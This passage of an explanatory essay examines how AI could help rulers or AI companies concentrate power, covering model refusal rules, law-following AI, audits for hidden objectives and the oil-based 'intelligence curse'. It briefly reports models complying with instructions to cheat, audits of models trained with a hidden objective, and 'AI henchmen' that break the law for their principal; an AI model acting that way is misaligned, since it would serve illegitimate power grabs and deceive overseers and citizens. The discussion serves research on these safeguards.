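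A ruler might also come to depend on the company that supplies the AI instead of on thousands of officers. The company could withdraw the AI, refuse to update it or change how it behaves, so the ruler would face the same guardianship problem with the company as with an army. In terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition would be smaller, but its members would be very hard to replace, like the television owners in Peru.

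This dependence would be more serious in some countries than in others. Vladimir Putin took Vladimir Gusinsky's television company by jailing him, and a government could do the same to an AI executive within its reach. Hungary could not do this to Google or Meta. A small state could avoid foreign companies by downloading a freely available model and running it on its own computers, where the developer could not switch it off, but the system would be less capable and the state would still need engineers and chips. Developers are therefore a real check on rulers who buy AI from abroad, but a much weaker one in the few countries with leading AI companies of their own.

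A third doubt is about speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. On this view, an army would take years to buy automated weapons, rewrite its procedures and learn to trust them. Officers who stood to lose influence would have reason to slow this down.

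Davidson and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that competition between armies could make them adopt AI faster, especially if AI begins to speed up weapons research. A determined president could also order the civil service to adopt AI over its objections. Both sides may be right about different institutions. A government can buy software to check tax returns or search officials' emails without changing much else, and someone can verify the results. Handling a hostile crowd is far more open-ended. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, AI will help rulers enforce laws selectively and watch their staff well before it can replace their soldiers. Legislatures and courts would then have time to respond, unless the ruler had already captured them.

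### Rules for the AI itself

One response is to make AI refuse some orders, as human officials sometimes have. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic instructs Claude not to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. The company compares this with a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. In its Model Spec, OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode civic participation. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that the rules then in place for AI behaviour did not address the risk of coups.

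A rule of this kind is easiest to apply to flagrant requests, such as one for a plan to storm a parliament. A request to audit 50 companies is harder to recognize as misuse, even if all 50 finance the same party. Davidson and colleagues accept that some misuse would become visible only over many sessions. They recommend that companies keep logs and review them for patterns, and that several independent groups test whether users can persuade models to help.

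Experiments on lesser wrongdoing suggest that developers cannot assume AI models will refuse orders that a person would refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people and language models report die rolls on behalf of someone who earned more for higher numbers. When told to cheat outright, the models complied much more often than the people did. Forbidding the specific form of cheating reduced it more than a general reminder to behave ethically. The sums were small and the models are now old, so the results are only weak evidence of how a current model would respond to a coup.

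O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a broader rule in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve, and that the law should give agents duties without giving them rights. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey their principal even when that meant breaking the law. They consider obeying the law particularly important for AI acting for a government, since it would have the state's power behind it.

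Law-following AI agents would be most useful against an executive coup and least useful against autocratic legalism. When Hungary's parliament lowered the retirement age for judges, a law-following system would have sent out the retirement notices, because the law was valid at the time. South Korea's martial law was unconstitutional, but a system would have had to reach that conclusion within minutes, while the president insisted on the opposite. The Constitutional Court took 111 days, according to Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Davidson and colleagues also ask what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Requiring the system to do nothing until a court had ruled would have been enough in South Korea, but it could be dangerous in an army that has to respond to a real attack.

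### Suppliers, auditors and protected officials

Other safeguards are meant to prevent any one person from controlling enough AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent developers and divide command over it. This fails if the developers all secretly or carelessly rely on the same underlying model, because a fault or hidden loyalty in that model could then affect every system at once.

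Independent auditors could check a system for hidden loyalties before a government deploys it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer has. The researchers also chose the objective for the exercise, and a company with far better AI than its auditors might hide one more skilfully.

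Audits can also remove a safeguard against government abuse. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to disable its systems if a government misused them to seize power. An audit that found and removed it would make a coup by the company less likely, but the company could no longer use it to stop the government. Government supervision of AI companies involves the same trade-off.

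Nagawa proposes protecting officials by updating the laws on bureaucratic autonomy for an age of data. A law could stop ministers from combining personnel files with private messages, or require an independent body to approve dismissals that rely on software. South Korea shows why the details of such laws matter. Colonel Cho told troops not to cross the bridge but still faces trial for his part in the deployment. An officer who openly refused would have risked punishment for insubordination if the coup had succeeded. Hesitating would be less dangerous if the law clearly protected those who delay a doubtful order until someone can check it.

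A ruler set on taking power would try to remove these safeguards first, and each depends on someone different.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| Developers' rules for their models | The developer, or a government that can coerce it or train a model of its own |
| A legal duty for government AI to follow the law | The legislature, or a court that reinterprets the law |
| Several suppliers and divided command | The government that buys the systems |
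| Outside audits | The developer if they are voluntary, and the legislature if they are compulsory |
| Protection for officials | The legislature or the highest court |

Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-purpose models, and the company has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A single court judgment can remove an official's legal protection against dismissal, as *Trump v. Slaughter* did for members of America's independent commissions.

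Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but they still expect the measures to reduce the risk substantially. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and removing an audit or a second supplier would alert the people who lose influence. Davidson and colleagues also think many leaders are opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years removing safeguards first. That may be true of some, but Orbán spent three years capturing one court, so a leader with a secure majority and a long time in office might well have the patience.

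## Whether AI could free governments from taxpayers

A ruler whose machines had replaced soldiers and officials would still have to pay for the machines. Most governments raise their money by taxing people's work, so they gain when citizens are healthy, educated and productive. If AI did most of the work and earned most of the income, governments would lose that reason to look after people, even if elections went on as before. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that writing about AI and democracy tends to overlook this kind of change. Most of it deals with deepfakes, bots and polarisation, which affect what voters believe but leave the underlying balance of power much as it was.

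### Why a government might stop needing its people

According to the historical part of the argument, rulers shared power with people whose money and work they needed. Von Knebel describes how governments raised taxes to pay for wars and citizens demanded the vote in return. In the late nineteenth century, American and British factory owners also came to depend on educated workers, which made universal schooling more attractive to those in power. Von Knebel doubts that this persuaded many individual owners, since the benefits of schooling took decades to appear and any one firm got few of them.

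Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare advanced AI with oil. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on its citizens. If the resource is oil, the state has to pay to get it to port, but it earns nothing extra from better schools. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to neglect their people in the same way, which they call the intelligence curse. Even if parents always want human teachers, the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, which needs some workers and eventually runs out.

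*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose power without a coup or a plot. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without human work. As AI takes over that work, people gradually lose influence over all three. In the milder version, citizens still vote, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Crime may fall and services may improve, but the government would lose less than it does now by taking away civil liberties, because it would no longer need much from the people who objected.

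Hadshar adds in *Extreme power concentration* that AI might change the economy so fast that elections would be too infrequent to matter. In one hypothetical scenario, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between the two largest, but a government council that relies on one company's AI forecasts economic collapse, and the proposal is dropped.

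In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), Jackson and Woolley warn that AI could concentrate wealth and power until only a façade of democracy remained. In their view, rich people tolerate demands for redistribution because they need an educated workforce, and may stop once they believe AI can replace those workers. Jackson and Woolley think this danger is years or decades away and depends on how people choose to use AI. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), considers a similar outcome unlikely but very damaging. He thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

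All these accounts describe incentives, and a government may not act on an incentive to neglect people. Retired people in rich democracies usually receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions. This may be partly because workers expect to retire one day. But it also suggests that votes can protect people whose work the state no longer needs, if votes still decide who governs.

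### Who would capture whom

The argument contains two predictions. In the first, the government controls the AI companies and funds itself from their income, so the ruler no longer needs taxpayers and becomes stronger. Vladimir Putin's government gained similar control of oil income when it broke up Yukos. In the second, the companies become so important to the budget that no government dares to oppose them. The ruler is then weak, and elections matter little because every candidate has to satisfy the same few firms.

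*The Intelligence Curse* makes both predictions, since it expects states to live on corporate taxes and AI companies to gain economic power that only states have had before. Hadshar's merger scenario fits the second prediction. In the Spanish translation of their essay, *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), Jackson and Woolley suggest that technology billionaires may want to keep the appearance of democracy and some of its features, because a powerful autocrat would threaten their independence. They also write that some promoters of AI go further than earlier oligarchs and want to replace the state instead of capturing it.

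A government would find an AI company harder to seize than an oil company. Yukos's oil stayed in the ground when its owner went to prison, but skilled researchers can emigrate, and a model soon falls behind its competitors if nobody improves it. The data centres would remain, however, so the more fully AI could replace the researchers, the easier it would be for a government to take over an AI company by force.

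### What oil money did to autocracies

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews the evidence for the resource curse, the idea that natural wealth harms government. The best-supported finding is that oil helps autocracies last. One analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic. But oil and gas are the only natural resources consistently linked to less democracy. This suggests that a large income from sources other than taxpayers is not always enough to cause the curse, and AI income might not cause it either.

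Studies disagree about how oil affects countries that are already democratic. Some find that it makes them more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that it harms only those that are poor or have weak institutions. But seven studies within single countries all found that windfalls from oil or similar sources helped elected local officials stay in office. In Brazil, extra money from the federal government raised mayors' chances of re-election and lowered the education level of the candidates. These incumbents used public money to win elections and did not cancel them, which resembles electoral autocracy more than dictatorship.

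The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can cut taxes and hand out more favours, so people make fewer demands. Ross calls the cross-country evidence for this somewhat fragile. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia gives the explanation some support. Villagers monitored public officials more closely after a treatment that involved taxation, but not after one that involved a windfall. The experiment cannot show how a whole country would react, but it tests the link between paying taxes and monitoring the government, on which the intelligence curse depends.

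Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no sign that resource wealth held back democracy. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared each country with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography. They concluded that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with this result for the period before the late 1970s. But no country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, so more than half of the period provides no evidence about oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil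 producers. With a threshold of $500, they were five times as likely to become democratic. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that many oil states became more democratic over time, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

Andersen and Ross argue that the change came from nationalisation. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies known as the Seven Sisters kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Rulers could then spend the profit.

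Ross produced some of the main evidence for the curse, so he is not a neutral judge, but his review reports that another team found the same break around 1980. The explanation for the break is less certain. Many of the richest oil states are neighbours in the Middle East, and the Cold War ended during the later period, so oil income was not the only difference between the two groups.

This history supports the prediction that a government with AI income would become less accountable, but not the prediction that AI companies would capture it. On average, oil had no measurable effect on democratisation when foreign companies kept most of the profit. There were still serious individual cases. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, after he nationalised a British oil company. Foreign oil firms are also an imperfect comparison for American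 AI companies, which have more reason to influence their own country's elections.

### Why some oil states look after their people

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is still a strong democracy. It has saved much of the money in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service, working courts and an active press when it discovered oil. The paper also cites research in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

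Masi and colleagues (2024) found something similar for taxation. Income from resources such as oil weakened governments' ability to collect taxes, except where political institutions constrained the executive. If AI works like oil, it would do the most harm in countries where the ruler has already removed the checks on his power. But Norway's success is limited evidence about AI, because its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians to work.

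Autocrats with similar oil income can also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

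A ruler who does not need people's taxes may still need their acquiescence. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could also remove the threat of revolt. An autocrat who needed neither taxes nor acquiescence would have little reason to share AI income, but the change in revenue alone would not create that danger.

### How far AI companies are from replacing taxpayers

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. The US Treasury estimated in its *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for July that the federal government would receive $5.48 trillion in the fiscal year ending that September. OpenAI's revenue was about 0.9% of that, or a little over three days of federal income. The government took in $369 billion in October 2026, according to Reuters' *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget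 deficit of $404 billion* (2026).

Even this comparison overstates the potential tax revenue, because corporate tax applies to profits, not sales. The Next Web reported that OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If every dollar of its sales had been profit, the 21% federal tax would have raised $10.5 billion, about 0.2% of federal receipts.

Suppose AI companies had to supply a share $a$ of total receipts $G$. If they kept a fraction $m$ of their sales as profit and paid tax on it at rate $t$, the sales they needed would be

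$$\frac{aG}{mt}$$

The table uses the Treasury's estimate for $G$. A share of 30% would match Norway's dependence on oil, and 78% is the rate at which Norway taxes oil profits.

| Profit margin | Tax rate | Sales needed for 30% of receipts | Sales needed for 50% of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | $26 trillion | $43 trillion |
| 50% | 21% | $16 trillion | $26 trillion |
| 50% | 78% | $4.2 trillion | $7.0 trillion |

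The smallest of these figures is more than 80 times OpenAI's revenue and about six times the yearly sales of Walmart, one of the world's largest companies by revenue. If sales started at $50 billion and doubled every year, they would reach $4.2 trillion in six to seven years and $43 trillion in almost ten. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it was a year earlier, but its annualised revenue then hardly changed for two months.

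Such sales would be possible only if AI replaced a large part of human work. Hadshar estimates that the world spends about $50 trillion a year on labour, so a company that sold a substitute for most of it could in principle earn trillions. But competition would probably push the price of AI well below the wages it replaced. Still, if unemployment reduced the taxes the government collected from workers, it could come to depend on AI companies with much smaller sales.

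OpenAI is also only one company, and many other firms make AI, supply chips or earn more by using AI. A better test is how much of a government's revenue comes from companies rather than people. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine propose watching whether countries move away from that average.

The United States is still far from passing this test. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied $2.83 trillion of the government's $3.32 trillion in revenue in the first seven months of the fiscal year, or 85%, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*. Some of this was tax on investments and business income, but taxes withheld at source, mostly from wages, alone made up 67%. Corporate tax receipts fell from the year before, according to the office's *Monthly Budget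 Review for May 2026*. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the government spent $1.99 trillion more than it took in over the full year, so it also depended heavily on lenders.

### Whether the gains would stay in a few hands

If several companies sell similar AI, or anyone can download a capable model and run it, prices fall and users keep more of the gains. Hadshar accepts that strong competition could help keep power spread out. But workers replaced by a free model still lose their wages, and the profits may move to the owners of whatever remains scarce. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, computing power and robots to keep their value. A government could fund itself by taxing the owners of these assets, so open models do more to prevent AI companies from capturing the government than to keep workers important to it.

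People without jobs would still have votes and a strong interest in taxing AI. Hadshar lists this kind of political response among the reasons power might stay distributed, but doubts that elections could keep up with very rapid change. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind its rivals.

The speed of automation therefore matters a great deal, but forecasts of it are unreliable. In a 2023 survey cited by Hadshar, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of fully automating labour only by 2116. The two questions are similar enough that a 69-year gap is hard to justify, and the survey predates much of AI's recent progress.

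*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point in gradual disempowerment scenarios, the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment would more likely cause a political crisis while many workers, soldiers and officials were still needed. The crisis might lead to higher taxes on AI, or bring to power a leader who promised order and then removed the checks on his rule.

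Owners of AI companies also compete with one another, and none of them would want a rival to control the state. This makes it harder for one person to take all the power, but owners may still not defend each other. Putin moved against the Russian oligarchs one at a time, and the others mostly kept quiet to protect their own companies. Competing owners might instead agree to share power among themselves and exclude everyone else.

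### An index of exposure

A pilot index of 27 countries is meant to measure how vulnerable each is to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. It covers economic inequality, the quality of information, divisions within the elite, the state's ability to regulate AI, and polarisation. It combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 about the general health of democracy. Higher scores mean less vulnerability, and they range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark. The ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies.

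This result follows partly from the index's design. Three quarters of the indicators measure democracy in general, and the designers included them so that authoritarian countries would score worse than democracies with the same level of AI. The high scores of liberal democracies are therefore not independent evidence that democracy protects a country from AI.

The order of the countries also depends on how the designers combine the five scores. They use the ordinary average, which lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A geometric average multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so one low score lowers a country's result much more. Suppose one country scores 80 in four areas and 20 in the fifth, while another scores 65 in all five. The first ranks higher on the ordinary average, by 68 to 65, but lower on the geometric one, by 61 to 65. New Zealand, which has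 a relatively weak score for polarisation, falls from 10th to 19th under the geometric method.

V-Dem averages the results of two similar methods rather than choosing between them. Neither approach can settle whether a healthy economy compensates for a polarised public, and nobody can yet check the rankings against cases of backsliding that AI caused. The index also leaves out AI inside the executive branch, so it does not measure whether a leader could use AI to replace or monitor officials. It is more useful as a list of weaknesses to investigate than as a ranking.

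### Competition law, taxes and shared ownership

Competition law is best suited to the danger that companies capture the government. A government that can buy AI from several firms, and collects tax from all of them, can risk offending one. Montesinos could similarly do without any one politician in Peru, but not without a large television channel. There is no direct evidence that breaking up AI companies would protect democracy. Competition would also not make workers necessary again, and by lowering profits it would leave the state with less to tax.

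The history of oil suggests that a policy that weakens dominant companies by transferring their profits to a ruler could also help that ruler stay in power. The Seven Sisters oil companies colluded to control world supplies, and governments in oil-producing countries did the most to end their dominance. According to Andersen and Ross, those governments then gained the income that helped autocrats stay in power.

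Taxes on AI income could pay for pensions, schools or a regular payment to everyone. Norway shows that a democracy can tax a valuable industry heavily and save the proceeds for the public. AI might be harder to tax than oil, because companies can move software and profits abroad but not oilfields. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could make the original problem worse. If people lived on payments from the state instead of paying taxes to it, the state would gain economic power over them, and they would have to trust it not to use that power.

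The Indonesian experiment suggests one way to reduce this danger. A government could pay AI income to citizens as a right and then tax part of it back, so that people would notice what the state took and have a reason to ask how it spent the money. A ruler could still stop the payments, so courts or a legislature outside his control would need to protect them.

Shared ownership would give people an income from AI as owners rather than welfare recipients. *When Capital Buys Intelligence* raises the possibility of providing AI itself as a public good. State ownership carries the risk that Andersen and Ross found in oil. A study of five former Soviet countries, described in Ross's review, found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. A public fund with independent managers may be safer, but Norway's fund works under a government that voters can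 remove.

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a public oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil income fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend, like any other spending, needed the legislature's approval and could be vetoed by the governor. Residents still receive the dividend, but they have less control over it than they would over shares they owned.

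Citizens who are given AI shares might sell them to a small group of buyers. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's industry. A ban on selling AI shares would prevent this, but the legislature could later repeal it.
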